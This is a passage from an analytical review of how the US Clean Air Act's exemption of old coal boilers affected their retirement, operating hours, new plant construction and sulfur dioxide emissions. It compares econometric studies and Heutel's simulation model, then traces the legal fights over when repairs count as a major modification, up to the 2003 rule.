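Upgrades create a different problem, because a major modification ends an old boiler's exemption. If owners gave up the exemption only for boilers worth upgrading, those still exempt would be the worse ones, and comparing them with the rest would be misleading. Bialek and colleagues avoided this by classifying each boiler by its original status. Settlements ended the exemptions of 275 boilers between 1999 and 2015, but the study still counts them as exempt. This probably makes its estimate smaller than the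 effect of keeping the exemption throughout.

Overall, the study is good evidence that the exemption delayed retirements and increased hours, but the exact numbers deserve much less confidence.

### Where the exemption mattered less

Strict state limits weakened the effect, as the replacement model predicts. They raised costs for exempt boilers but had almost no influence on boilers that already complied with New Source Review, which was usually stricter, so the exempt boilers' advantage shrank.

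The effect was also weaker in non-attainment areas. For a very small boiler with no other sulfur limit, the exemption added about 2,500 operating hours a year in a county with acceptable air, but only about 630 in a non-attainment area. The retirement result reversed there, and exempt boilers were 1.7 percentage points more likely to close in a given year than regulated ones. However, this reversal is based on very few regulated boilers.

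The authors suggest several reasons. States may have pressured the dirtiest plants in ways that don't show up in written emission limits. Press coverage and local politics may also have pushed owners to cut pollution voluntarily.

Large boilers gained fewer hours than small ones, which makes sense because a large boiler already runs for most of the 8,760 hours in a year.

The effect on hours also varied with ownership. It was nearly half as large when the researchers added boilers owned by, for example, states and cities. Among investor-owned utilities, it was about the same as in the main sample, and the effect on retirement was somewhat larger. Many of these utilities charged regulated prices, so the results suggest that the exemption affected price-regulated utilities too, as Bushnell and Wolfram expected.

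Until about 2010, the exemption added roughly 1,000 operating hours a year. After that, its effect on hours was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. By then, gas prices had fallen and the government had announced new environmental rules. The effect on retirement stayed statistically significant but varied much more from year to year.

The reason exempt boilers ran more is less clear. A scrubber uses some of the plant's own electricity, which leaves less to sell. But once the researchers adjusted for age and size, exempt boilers delivered only a few tenths of a percentage point more of their output to the grid, too little to explain hundreds of extra hours. The other costs of running a scrubber probably mattered more. In an earlier study, *Capacity Utilization and New Source Bias* (1993), Stanton also found that plants subject to the new-source rules ran less than exempt ones.

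### Why the damage estimate fell

To estimate the cost of the exemption, Bialek and colleagues first calculated how much extra sulfur dioxide it caused. They assumed that coal plants would have run the same total number of hours without it, with regulated boilers covering whatever the exempt ones no longer did. The extra emissions are then:

(N × Δh + h × ΔN) × (e_old − e_new) + H × Δe

N is the number of exempt boilers and h is the hours each one runs. Δh is the extra hours per boiler and ΔN is the number of boilers that would otherwise have closed. The difference e_old − e_new is how much more an exempt boiler emits per hour than a regulated one. H is the total hours that exempt boilers run, and Δe is how much the exemption raises their own emissions per hour.

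The last term is separate from the old-plant effect, because an exempt boiler without a scrubber pollutes more in every hour it runs, even if it closes on schedule and runs no extra hours. The damage estimate therefore covers the whole exemption, and only part of that damage comes from plants running longer or harder.

A rough calculation suggests that this last term was large. Bialek and colleagues covered about 500 exempt boilers. In the working paper, exempt boilers average 251 megawatts and run 6,072 hours a year, and the exemption added an estimated 2.05 pounds of sulfur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for each hour of operation. Multiplying these figures gives about 780,000 tons a year, about half the total in the year with the highest emissions.

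The working paper estimates that in that year, 1998, the boilers would have emitted about 1.6 million tons less than the 5.2 million they did. The researchers multiplied the extra tons in each county by an estimate of the harm that one more ton does there, and arrived at a total of $65 billion in 2000 dollars, or about $40,000 a ton.

Bialek and colleagues warned that this method tends to overstate the total harm. Their figures measured the harm from a small increase in pollution, but removing the exemption would have cut emissions by more than a million tons. Their totals fell steeply over time, to about 0.5 million tons of extra emissions and slightly more than $10 billion in harm in 2017, or around $20,000 a ton. Since they used the same county figures for every year, the lower harm per ton must come from a change in where the extra emissions occurred.

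The published estimate of up to $2.5 billion is less than 4 percent of the earlier one. Bialek and colleagues call it conservative, but their abstract doesn't explain the change. Weaker effects on retirement or hours can't be the reason, because both effects grew. They also didn't drop a source of pollution, since the new figure still covers delayed retirements, higher use and higher emission rates.

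Leaving out the earlier, dirtier years would not fully explain the change either, because even the working paper's figure for 2017 was about four times the new maximum. Most of the change must come from a lower value per ton, a much smaller estimate of extra tons, or both. At the old value of $40,000 a ton, $2.5 billion corresponds to about 62,000 tons. If the extra emissions were still 1.6 million tons, the value would have to be about $1,600 a ton.

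The effect on emission rates may explain the change, because it was a large part of the old total and nearly vanished when the researchers compared boilers of similar age. This is only a guess. Until there is a clear explanation, it is best to use the published figure and treat the $65 billion as superseded.

Both estimates leave out some of the harm from the exemption. They count only sulfur dioxide, not carbon dioxide or the other pollutants from boilers that would have closed. The working paper's assumption about total coal generation also leaves out any switch from coal to other fuels that higher costs would have caused.

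### Comparisons between states and between countries

Earlier researchers mostly compared places with strict air rules to places with lenient ones. If strict rules make new plants more expensive, utilities under strict rules should keep old plants longer. Maloney and Brady (1988), in *Capital Turnover and Marketable Pollution Rights*, measured strictness by how much state air-quality agencies spent. They found that utilities in stricter states had older plants, which Bushnell and Wolfram describe as a slowdown in replacement during the 1970s.

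In *Differential Environmental Regulation*, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied the years from 1969 to 1983. They estimated plant age, regulation and emissions together because each can influence the others. For example, a state with old, dirty plants may regulate more strictly because of them. They too found that regulation raised the age of plants, but that the extra age had no significant effect on total emissions.

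Supporters of the old-plant effect often cite these two studies, but neither compares exempt plants with regulated ones. They show that plants were older where regulation was stricter, which could have other causes. An industrial state with slow growth in electricity demand, for instance, might have both a large air-quality agency and little need for new plants. Both studies also rely mainly on data from before the scrubber requirement could have had much effect, since few plants subject to it would have opened by 1983.

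Bushnell and Wolfram looked at a later period, using retirements of coal, oil and gas units between 1981 and 2002. They estimated a hazard model, which gives the chance that a unit still running this year will retire in the next. Leaving out the controls, the model is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁N + b₂(N × F))

Here h₀(t) is the underlying chance of retirement, N is 1 if the unit's county is a non-attainment area, and F is the fraction of counties in the state that are non-attainment areas. The model uses each county's status from two years earlier, because closing a big plant can clean the air enough for its county to meet the standard.

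Coal units in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere. The figure was only slightly lower for counties that failed the sulfur dioxide standard. We would expect old plants in these non-attainment areas to stay open longer, because a replacement plant there needs stricter controls.

Bushnell and Wolfram offer some explanations. Regulators may have pressed owners to close plants in polluted counties. An owner who closed a plant there could also sell the emission reductions as offsets to another company that wanted to build. And the owner could build the replacement in a different county, where the rules were easier.

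But among units in ozone non-attainment areas, those in states with many other non-attainment counties were significantly less likely to retire. If every other county in the state also failed the standard, this difference was big enough to cancel a coal unit's higher chance of closing. Bushnell and Wolfram interpret this as the effect of the exemption, because the owner had nowhere nearby to build more cheaply. Allowing for growth in local manufacturing did not change the result.

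This evidence is suggestive at best, and it comes from a draft labeled preliminary. New coal plants needed scrubbers everywhere by then, so the EPA-commissioned estimate of the cost of controls was only slightly higher in non-attainment areas ($8.40 to $9.80 per MWh) than elsewhere ($7.30 to $9.80). Comparing the two kinds of area captures only this small difference, not the full cost of complying, so it could miss most of the effect on old plants even if that effect was large.

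Comparing countries avoids part of this problem, because they differ in how much stricter their limits are for new plants than for old ones. In *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues compared coal-fired units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. They measured the gap between the limits on sulfur and nitrogen oxides for existing plants and those for new plants. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary of the 2020 journal version, plants retired significantly later where the gap was bigger.

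This design makes it easier to separate the effect of age from that of exemption, since two plants of the same age can face very different gaps. Its weakness is that countries also differ in fuel prices, demand and plant ownership, any of which could affect when a plant closes. Still, like the American comparison of boilers, it suggests that exempting old plants kept them open longer, and the two comparisons have different main flaws. Heutel's model of American boilers, which simulates owners' decisions, implies the same.

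### Industries without an obvious effect

Levinson (1999) found no significant relationship between exemptions and the age of factories in commercial printing and paint manufacturing. Bialek and colleagues describe this as a study of New Source Review, but its title, *Grandfather Regulations, New Source Bias, and State Air Toxics Regulations*, refers to state rules on toxic pollutants, so the study is probably better evidence about exemptions in general than about the rules for coal plants.

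A null result in these industries doesn't contradict the findings for power plants, where controls are expensive and equipment wears out slowly. A printing company may replace its presses for reasons that have little to do with air pollution, such as speed or print quality.

Results for manufacturing more broadly are mixed. Bushnell and Wolfram report that Becker and Henderson (2000) found some evidence that plants lasted longer under rules that exempted existing factories. But List, Millimet and McHone (2004), who studied factories in New York State from 1980 to 1990, found that such rules had little effect on whether existing plants closed. So an exemption does not keep every kind of old equipment in use for noticeably longer.

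### Old plants that lost output

*Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, a 2022 paper by Clay, Jha and colleagues, found that some old power plants ran less after the Clean Air Act. They digitised records for almost every fossil-fuel power plant in the country, then compared coal plants in counties that violated the air-quality standards ("non-attainment" counties) with those in counties that met them, before and after the 1970 Act took effect. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, any new gap between them is an effect of the regulation.

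In the non-attainment counties, plants that had opened before 1963 had large losses in output and productivity that lasted for decades. Productivity here means how much electricity a plant gets from its fuel, labour and equipment, without counting the harm from pollution. Plants that opened between 1963 and 1971 had only small losses, which were not statistically significant.

Fossil-fuel plants built after 1972 made up for most of the lost output and, because they were more productive, offset about half of the productivity loss. Clay and colleagues estimate that the Act lowered the industry's average productivity by roughly 2 percent, costing about $2.3 billion a year in 2020 dollars.

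This shift in production from old plants to new ones doesn't necessarily contradict the old-plant effect, because the study compares old plants in polluted counties with old plants in cleaner ones. It measures how much state and local regulation hurt the old plants, which the exemption never freed from state plans. It can't show how much they would have run if they had also needed scrubbers, and they might well have lost even more output.

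The result also fits the other evidence on non-attainment areas. Bushnell and Wolfram found that plants in these areas closed sooner, and Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption was worth less there.

Clay and colleagues also found that the estimated losses shrank when they dropped the early years of data, and were no longer statistically significant when the data began in the mid-1960s. Almost all of the effect came from the first list of non-attainment counties in 1972, and later changes to the list made little difference. This is a concern for Bushnell and Wolfram's analysis, which uses non-attainment status from 1978 onwards.

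Clay and colleagues' explanation is that utilities saw regulation coming. An earlier Clean Air Act, passed in 1963, gave the federal government its first, limited authority to control air pollution, and utilities began planning for stricter rules. They built taller smokestacks and were less likely to put new plants in counties with pollution monitors. By 1970, a federal report on power-plant construction noted that many new coal units would leave room for sulfur-removal equipment still in development.

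This supports Kaplow's argument that owners adapt to laws they expect. It also weakens the claim that all owners of exempt plants were surprised, at least for plants designed in the last few years before the 1971 cut-off.

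## Whether the exemption deterred new plants and raised total pollution

When owners keep old plants open longer, they need fewer new ones, and old plants usually pollute more. Critics of the exemption draw three conclusions from this. The mildest is that utilities built fewer new plants. A stronger claim is that total pollution was higher than it would have been under a uniform rule. The strongest is that it was higher than with no federal standard at all. Only this last claim would make the policy self-defeating, because a policy that is much worse than a uniform rule can still be much better than no standard.

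The hypothetical plant from the replacement example shows how much these claims can differ. Its owner would replace it after 15 years if there were no rule, after 25 years if only new plants needed controls, and after 17 years if every plant needed them. Suppose the old plant emits 50,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year without controls, a new plant emits 30,000 tons without controls, and either plant emits 5,000 tons with them.

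| Policy (invented figures) | Total emissions after 25 years | Total emissions after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,050,000 tons | 1,500,000 tons |
| Controls on new plants only | 1,250,000 tons | 1,325,000 tons |
| Controls on every plant | 125,000 tons | 200,000 tons |

By year 25, the rule covering only new plants has led to 200,000 more tons of emissions than having no rule, because the old plant ran ten extra years. After that, the rule cuts emissions by 25,000 tons a year, which makes up the difference by year 33. Emissions are far lower throughout under the uniform rule.

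The result depends heavily on how much the new plant would have emitted without a rule. If it would have emitted 40,000 tons a year instead of 30,000, the ten-year delay would add only 100,000 tons, and the cuts required by the rule would offset that in less than three years.

### Heutel's model of an owner's choices

Nobody can observe the 1980s without the exemption, so Heutel simulated them. His model follows individual boilers at power plants that burn coal, oil or gas. Each year, the owner decides whether to keep the boiler, replace it with a new coal boiler, or replace it with one that burns oil or gas. The owner of a coal boiler also decides whether to add a scrubber and whether to pay extra for low-sulfur coal. Every owner chooses how much fuel to burn. Slightly simplified, the profit for the year is:

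y = A × f(v, m, b) − F − xG − pcm − τu(e/m)

The first term is the revenue from a boiler of age v and type b that burns m units of fuel, multiplied by a random productivity factor A. F is the cost of a new boiler, which is zero if the owner keeps the old one. G is the cost of a scrubber, and x is 1 if the owner adds one this year and 0 otherwise. Low-sulfur coal costs an extra p per unit, and c is 1 if the owner buys it.

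The last term represents the federal standard as an imaginary tax, τ, on emissions per unit of fuel (e/m). Heutel taxed the emission rate rather than total emissions because the New Source Performance Standards limit pounds emitted per million BTU. The variable u is 1 for a regulated boiler and 0 for an exempt one, so the owner of an exempt boiler pays no tax.

The owner also thinks about later years:

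V(this year's state) = max { y + 0.95 × E[V(next year's state)] }

V is the value of owning the boiler, and E is the expected value. The state includes the boiler's age, fuel type and exempt status, and whether it has a scrubber. The owner values a dollar of profit a year from now at 95 cents today. If the owner replaces an exempt boiler, its age returns to 1 and u changes permanently from 0 to 1. The owner therefore weighs the gains from a newer boiler against its price and all future tax payments.

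Heutel estimated the model from federal records of about 1,800 boilers a year between 1985 and 1995. In 1985, 87 percent of them were exempt and 58 percent burned coal. He first estimated how emissions vary with age, fuel and equipment. His results imply that a scrubber cuts a coal boiler's emissions by about 73 percent and that low-sulfur coal cuts them by about 65 percent. He then estimated how fuel use, and therefore revenue, falls as a boiler ages.

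That left six unknown numbers: the costs of a coal boiler, an oil or gas boiler and a scrubber, the tax τ, and two numbers describing the productivity factor. For each set of values he tried, Heutel solved the model by computer, simulated the boilers' histories, and compared the results with the real shares of boilers that closed, burned coal or had scrubbers. He kept the set that matched best.

In the model's arbitrary units of money, a coal boiler costs 1,803 and a scrubber costs 61. The tax on a 20-year-old boiler burning ordinary coal without a scrubber would be 4.8 a year, and adding a scrubber would reduce it to 1.3. Even if that saving of 3.5 a year lasted forever, it would be worth only about 70 today. A scrubber is therefore barely worthwhile in the model unless the boiler will run for a very long time.

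### What the simulations found

Heutel started each simulation in 1985 and compared the results for 1995 with a baseline in which the law stayed the same.

| Change to the rules in 1985 | Replacement of boilers | Sulfur dioxide in 1995, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| End the exemption | About 350 more in the first year | 60 percent lower |
| Make the new-source standard 10 percent weaker | About 50 more, with coal boilers | 4 percent higher |
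| Make the new-source standard 10 percent stricter | About 40 fewer, with coal boilers | 10 percent lower |

Ending the exemption puts old and new plants under the same rule, which is also the comparison Bialek and colleagues used to estimate extra emissions. Nearly all the additional replacements burned oil or gas, which emit far less sulfur dioxide than coal. Heutel also ran a version in which owners had to replace each boiler with one of the same type. Emissions still fell by about 55 percent, this time because four times as many boilers had scrubbers by the tenth year.

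When the standard became stricter, owners of exempt boilers kept them longer because exempt status was worth more, while owners of regulated boilers replaced them sooner to reduce their tax. Most boilers were exempt, so total replacement fell. This supports the claim that a strict standard combined with an exemption discourages new plants.

Yet the stricter standard also reduced pollution, because owners built fewer coal boilers while the number of new oil and gas boilers hardly changed. A weaker standard increased both investment and pollution because owners built more coal boilers.

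### How far to trust the 60 percent

The size of the cut depends heavily on how the model represents the standard. When Heutel modeled it as a tax on total emissions instead of emissions per unit of fuel, ending the exemption cut emissions by only about 5 percent. Owners could then lower their tax by running old boilers less, so they had less reason to replace them.

Heutel preferred the tax on the emission rate because it is closer to the written standard, and he knew of no evidence that plants had met the standard by running less. But Stanton found that regulated plants ran less than exempt ones, which suggests that the actual cost of the rules depended partly on how much a plant ran. Heutel's preferred version leaves out that part of the cost. It also leaves out the extra hours that exempt boilers ran, because its tax doesn't affect how much fuel an owner burns.

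The estimate of the tax comes mainly from boilers aged 16 to 25, the only age group that included both exempt and regulated boilers. The regulated ones made up 1.4 percent of the data, or roughly 300 boiler-years. Among coal boilers in this age group, 56 percent of the regulated ones had scrubbers, compared with 11 percent of the exempt ones. The evidence on closures is much weaker. Heutel gives yearly closure rates of 2.3 percent for the regulated boilers and 0.9 percent for the exempt ones, but 2.3 percent of 300 boiler-years is only about seven closures. The manuscript also prints that same rate, to seven decimal places, for all boilers aged 26 to 35, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

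Exempt status was not random within this group either. Heutel suggests that some owners may have bargained with regulators over a boiler's official opening date. If the owners who bargained hardest were those with the highest pollution-control costs, the remaining regulated boilers would have had more scrubbers partly because scrubbers were cheaper for them, and the model would overestimate the effect of the standard. If the opposite happened, it would underestimate the effect, and Heutel could not tell which had happened.

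The model also underestimates how often the oldest boilers closed. About 7 percent of boilers over 35 years old closed each year, compared with 0.4 percent in the simulation. Over ten years, the actual rate would close about half of these boilers, while the simulated rate would close about 4 percent. The baseline therefore keeps too many old boilers open, which probably exaggerates how much ending the exemption would have cut emissions by 1995.

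Another weakness is that the model doesn't hold the electricity supply constant. Coal boilers burned more than 90 percent of the fuel in 1985, so the average one must have burned over six times as much as the average oil or gas boiler. When an owner in the model replaces a coal boiler with a gas boiler, much of the electricity is lost, whereas a real utility would have had to generate it somewhere else. The version in which owners replace boilers with the same type largely avoids this problem, so its 55 percent figure is better evidence than the 60 percent. But its scrubbers may be too cheap. In the main model, a scrubber costs about 3 percent as much as a coal boiler, while Bushnell and Wolfram put the cost at up to 30 percent of the plant's.

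Heutel's model assumes that equipment improves at the same rate whatever the law requires, which probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction. A rule that covered every old plant would have created a much larger market for scrubbers, which might have made them cheaper or more effective. In that case, emissions would have fallen further than the model predicts. Heutel expected this error to grow with time, so he reported results for only the first ten years.

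Heutel writes in the 2010 manuscript that exempt boilers made up 85 percent of all boilers but only 7 percent of fuel use. If this were true, it would undermine the whole result. The average regulated boiler would have burned about 75 times as much fuel as the average exempt one, but even his steepest estimate of how fuel use falls with age implies that a 40-year-old coal boiler burned about a quarter as much as a new one. Ending the exemption also couldn't have cut emissions by 60 percent unless exempt boilers emitted about 20 times as much per unit of fuel as regulated ones. By his estimates, even a scrubber and low-sulfur coal together cut emissions per unit of fuel by a factor of only about eight.

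The 7 percent is therefore almost certainly a mistake. In the working paper by Bialek and colleagues, regulated coal boilers were about twice as large as exempt ones and ran 17 percent more hours. At those ratios, if 85 percent of boilers were exempt, they would have used roughly 70 percent of the fuel. Heutel didn't use the 7 percent to fit the model, so the simulations don't depend on it. Georgia State University's repository lists the manuscript as the accepted text of Heutel's 2011 journal article, so the article may contain the same mistake.

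Despite these problems, a uniform rule would almost certainly have reduced pollution, since most exempt coal boilers had no scrubber, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. Heutel cites a simpler estimate by Biewald and colleagues (1998), who calculated that emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides would fall by 75 percent if every plant met the new-source standards. These figures don't show that a uniform rule would have been worth its cost, because they leave out what owners would have spent on retrofits.

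### Whether the standard was worse than nothing

Heutel's simulations don't directly test whether the policy raised total emissions, because they weaken the standard by 10 percent instead of removing it. But if the policy had raised emissions, we would expect weakening it to lower them, and in the model they rose. This is only modest evidence, because the model again lets total electricity production change, so a new coal boiler adds pollution without causing any old plant to run less.

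Studies of actual plants disagree about how much harm the delay did. Stavins reports that Maloney and Brady concluded the delay had harmed the environment. Nelson and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on emissions, and Heutel cites their estimate that emissions would have been about 35 percent higher without regulation. Harm from the delay is compatible with that estimate, because a delay can cancel part of a rule's benefit without cancelling all of it. The estimate covers both state and federal rules, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new-source standard.

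A simpler reason to doubt that the standard backfired on sulfur dioxide is that, without it, a new coal plant replacing an old one would probably have had no scrubber, and so would not have been much cleaner. Heutel's main estimate implies that a 40-year-old coal boiler emits about 21 percent more per unit of fuel than a 10-year-old one with the same equipment and type of coal (his other estimates range from 7 to 51 percent). Newer plants weren't becoming much more efficient either. Stavins cites Joskow and Schmalensee (1987), who found that the fuel efficiency of coal plants improved through the 1960s but levelled off in the 1970s.

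A gas-fired replacement would have been much cleaner, but gas plants didn't need scrubbers, so the scrubber requirement gave owners little reason to delay building them. In either case, the standard probably didn't raise sulfur dioxide emissions much, or for long, above what they would have been without it.

Each delayed replacement did more harm with cars, because by 1981 earlier standards had already made new cars cleaner than many of the old ones on the road. That helps explain why Gruenspecht found a temporary rise in some car emissions.

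### Why utilities stopped building coal plants

New coal plants almost disappeared after the 1980s, as Bushnell and Wolfram's count of new fossil-fuel capacity shows.

| Years | New coal capacity (gigawatts) | New oil capacity (gigawatts) | New gas capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–82 | 58.2 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| 1983–87 | 32.8 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 1988–92 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 15.5 |
| 1993–97 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 25.1 |
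| 1998–2003 | 0.8 | 0 | 122.5 |

The timing is consistent with the scrubber requirement having deterred new coal plants. Power plants took so long to build that most of those begun after the 1978 cut-off would have opened in the late 1980s or later, when new coal capacity collapsed.

But growth in electricity demand had also slowed, from around 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis to much less afterwards, so utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind. Total new fossil-fuel capacity fell from about 70 gigawatts in 1978–82 to 26 in 1988–92. If scrubbers had been the main reason utilities built fewer coal plants, we would expect gas plants to have made up most of the difference. But new gas capacity rose by less than 8 gigawatts between those two periods, while new coal capacity fell by 48.

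Federal law also restricted the use of gas in new power plants between 1978 and 1987, which favoured coal despite the scrubber requirement. Bushnell and Wolfram say gas then benefited from growing concern about construction costs, the deregulation of natural gas, and the more efficient combined-cycle plant, which uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. Independent power companies were also building more of the new plants, and they preferred gas because it needed less capital and was more flexible. These changes would have reduced investment in new coal plants even if old ones had never been exempt.

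Delayed retirements can explain only a small part of the decline. Owners closed just 0.8 gigawatts of coal capacity from 1988 to 1992. If the exemption had cut the retirement rate by 60 percent, as Bialek and colleagues estimate, owners would have closed about 2.1 gigawatts without it. The extra closures would have required only 1.2 gigawatts of replacements over five years.

The extra hours that old plants ran could have mattered more. The same study estimated an extra 1,150 hours a year per exempt boiler. Across all the exempt boilers, those hours would produce as much electricity as roughly 20 gigawatts of new coal plants. That figure probably overstates the effect on construction, because utilities build partly to meet peak demand, and the old plants would have been available at those times anyway.

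In a 2002 report to the president, the EPA found that New Source Review had not significantly impeded investment in new power plants. The agency had held four public hearings and reviewed more than 130,000 comments, but it was judging its own programme during a boom in gas plants. The boom shows that the permit process did not stop construction in general, but it is weak evidence about coal plants, which needed much more expensive controls.

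An ageing fleet doesn't prove that the exemption had an effect either. *The retirement cliff*, a study of more than a century of US power plants, found that their average age rose despite continued investment, partly because newer investment went into shorter-lived equipment. It suggests that investors may have been reacting to uncertainty about regulation. An investor who fears future rules may avoid building a coal plant even if current rules treat old and new plants alike.

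Comparisons between places give more direct evidence that strict rules discourage new construction. Stavins reports that Maloney and Brady found less investment in new power plants where air-quality regulation was stricter. Becker and Henderson found that regulation reduced the number of new factories in several industries between 1963 and 1992. However, a company that avoids a strict area may build in a more lenient one nearby, so these comparisons don't show how many fewer plants were built nationwide.

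The rules could also discourage unusually clean projects. Stavins describes work by Swift (2000) on combined heat and power systems, which generate electricity on site and use the waste heat in a factory or building. New Source Review required additional controls on gas turbines that were already clean, at more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, 25 to 75 times the cost of cutting emissions at existing sources. The problem came partly from requiring a particular technology, so applying the same requirement to old and new plants would not necessarily have solved it.

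The same is true of scrubbers at coal plants. A uniform rule would have required them at new plants too, which would have discouraged some construction. The exemption caused only the further loss of construction that came from old plants without scrubbers being cheaper to keep running.

Researchers could separate the effect of the scrubber requirement from those of demand, gas prices and capital costs by comparing regions with different access to low-sulfur coal. Under the 1971 limit, a new plant near cheap low-sulfur coal could often comply without a scrubber, so the revised standard raised its costs the most. If the requirement deterred construction, new coal projects should have fallen most in those regions after 1978, once researchers adjust for demand growth and gas prices. Utilities' planning documents could show whether the cost of a scrubber changed their decisions about building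 plants.

Isolating the exemption's effect would require comparing states, because state limits on old plants varied while the federal standard for new plants was much the same everywhere. If the exemption deterred construction, utilities should have built more new plants in states that were strict with old ones. Bialek and colleagues collected the state limits needed for this test, but strict states may also have been less welcoming to new coal plants, which could hide the effect.

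## When repairs turn an old plant into a new one

An owner can rebuild an old plant a piece at a time instead of replacing it. Coal plants normally lost efficiency as they aged. But by the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*, engineers could refurbish a plant well enough to keep it in regular operation, and this became more attractive than building a new plant with expensive pollution controls.

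Congress had tried to block this route. The Clean Air Act treats an old plant as new if its owner makes a "modification", meaning any physical change, or change in the method of operation, that increases the plant's emissions. A modification ends the plant's exemption, so the owner needs a New Source Review (NSR) permit before starting the work and usually has to add a scrubber. Hsu argues that grandfathering makes no sense without such a dividing line, because an owner could otherwise replace every part of a plant and still call it old.

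Keohane, Mansur and Voynov point out in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (2007) that the definition, taken literally, covers nearly every repair. Replacing a leaking boiler tube is a physical change, and a plant that breaks down less often runs more and pollutes more. The EPA therefore narrowed the definition in its regulations by exempting "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" and requiring the increase in emissions to be significant. The owner checks the increase first for the project alone and then for the whole plant, including other recent changes there. The project needs a permit only if both increases are significant.

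### Why the line is hard to draw

In 1988 Wisconsin Electric asked the EPA whether a planned overhaul of several old coal units would count as routine. The EPA decided it would not, because the work was unusual and would extend the units' lives. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed that the overhaul was not routine, but it rejected the EPA's forecast of emissions, which assumed that the renovated units would run continuously. The ruling partly supports both Bushnell and Wolfram, who say the court upheld the EPA's decision, and Keohane and colleagues, who describe the ruling as a victory for the industry.

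The forecast matters because the owner needs the permit before doing the work, when nobody knows how much the plant will run afterwards. In 1992 the EPA issued a rule, known as the WEPCo rule after the company's initials, which let utilities leave out of the forecast any increase in emissions that came from growing demand for electricity. Bushnell and Wolfram read it as also allowing projects that raised emissions only because they made the plant more efficient, so that it ran more.

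Wisconsin Electric's overhaul was expensive enough to look like rebuilding. A harder case came in 2000, when Detroit Edison wanted to use a periodic overhaul to replace failing blades in two steam turbines with a newer "dense pack" design that would have made the units more reliable and efficient. A regional EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification.

An invented boiler shows how a more efficient plant can fail the test.

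| Invented boiler | Sulfur dioxide per hour | Hours a year | Sulfur dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 2.00 tons | 6,000 | 12,000 tons |
| After replacing worn boiler tubes | 2.00 tons | 7,000 | 14,000 tons |
| After fitting efficient turbine blades | 1.94 tons | 6,300 | 12,222 tons |

The new blades let the plant produce the same electricity with 3 percent less coal, so its hourly emissions fall by 3 percent. But the plant is now cheaper to run, so the company uses it for 300 more hours a year. When a project cuts hourly emissions by a fraction g, yearly emissions still rise if running hours grow by more than g/(1 − g). For a 3 percent cut, that threshold is only 3.1 percent, or about 186 hours.

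Detroit Edison eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its level before the overhaul. It could still burn less fuel per unit of electricity, but it couldn't use the better turbines to generate more. Critics thought this limit removed much of the reason for such projects. A supporter of the ruling could answer that the trigger was meant to prevent plants without modern controls from running longer hours.

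The courts also disagreed about what "routine" meant. In a case against Ohio Edison that Hsu describes, the court gave weight to the company's accounts, which listed the work as a capital expense. In a case against Duke Energy, the court instead looked at what was common practice in the industry. On that view, a repair that each plant needs once in 30 years can be routine if most plants eventually get it. A third court reached the same result in a case against Alabama Power but relied on the EPA's own past practice. The courts did agree that the answer depended on the nature, extent, frequency and cost of each project, so an owner could rarely be sure in advance whether a project was routine.

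Hsu concluded that no definition of a major modification would end the litigation, because so much money was at stake. This may be too pessimistic about triggers in general, since some events are much easier to identify than a major repair. A change of owner is one example, and a rule for AI chips could use it as the trigger.

### The lawsuits of 1999

The EPA did little to enforce the trigger in the 1980s, and most utilities kept refurbishing their plants without asking for permits. The agency's attitude changed in 1998, when it complained in a notice that utilities were making substantial changes to old units without reporting them, and tentatively proposed dropping the 1992 allowance for growth in demand. The trade press reported that the agency had also asked boiler manufacturers for information on every coal unit above 25 megawatts built since 1930.

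On 3 November 1999, the Justice Department sued seven utilities on the EPA's behalf over work at 24 plants. The EPA also issued an administrative order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, over work at seven more plants. Further cases in 2000 brought the total to 46 plants. Some of the alleged violations dated back to 1979, but most were from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

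The EPA wanted the owners to install modern controls or close the plants, and to pay penalties of up to $27,500 for each day of violation. At that rate, a single ten-year violation could cost about $100 million.

Utilities claimed to be stunned. They said the EPA had radically changed its definition of routine work, so that even replacing steam tubes or turbine blades with similar parts might now end a plant's exemption. The EPA replied that its interpretation had not changed, and that these projects had increased capacity and extended the plants' lives. Neither account is entirely convincing. Utilities had reason to know after the Wisconsin Electric ruling in 1990 that life-extending work could need a permit, but the EPA had also not challenged some of the disputed projects for almost 20 years.

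The Congressional Research Service asked in *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000) whether the suits would reduce emissions or just lead to expensive litigation, and they did both. By 2006, according to Hsu, nine large power companies had agreed to install $3.9 billion worth of pollution controls. Virginia Power, for example, agreed to fit scrubbers to four units and nitrogen oxide controls to eight, and to pay a $5.3 million penalty, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Strategies for Reducing Multiple Emissions from Power Plants*. The company was not among those sued in November 1999, but the EPA sent it a notice of violation the following June.

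But settlements were slow to reach the rest of the industry. The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) lists 432 large coal boilers that had no controls for either sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides in 2004. They made up 56 percent of large coal boilers and 45 percent of the capacity.

### The 20 percent rule and the Duke Energy decision

The lawsuits made NSR a major target for lobbying after George W. Bush became president in 2001. The administration first hoped to replace much of NSR with a national cap on emissions. When the bill to create the cap stalled in Congress, the EPA rewrote its own regulations instead. GAO reported that the EPA had found in internal assessments that some of the planned changes could affect the pending lawsuits, and that it altered those changes before publishing them.

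In August 2003, the EPA issued a rule that treated replacing equipment as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost. This gave owners the certainty they had lacked, but the limit was generous. For the $600 million plant in Hsu's example, it would have allowed up to $120 million of work. Bushnell and Wolfram describe the limit as annual. If so, an owner who stayed just below it could have spent the price of a whole plant in a little over five years. Hsu expected owners to split bigger projects into smaller ones, and thought that under such a rule almost no modification would ever make an old plant count as new.

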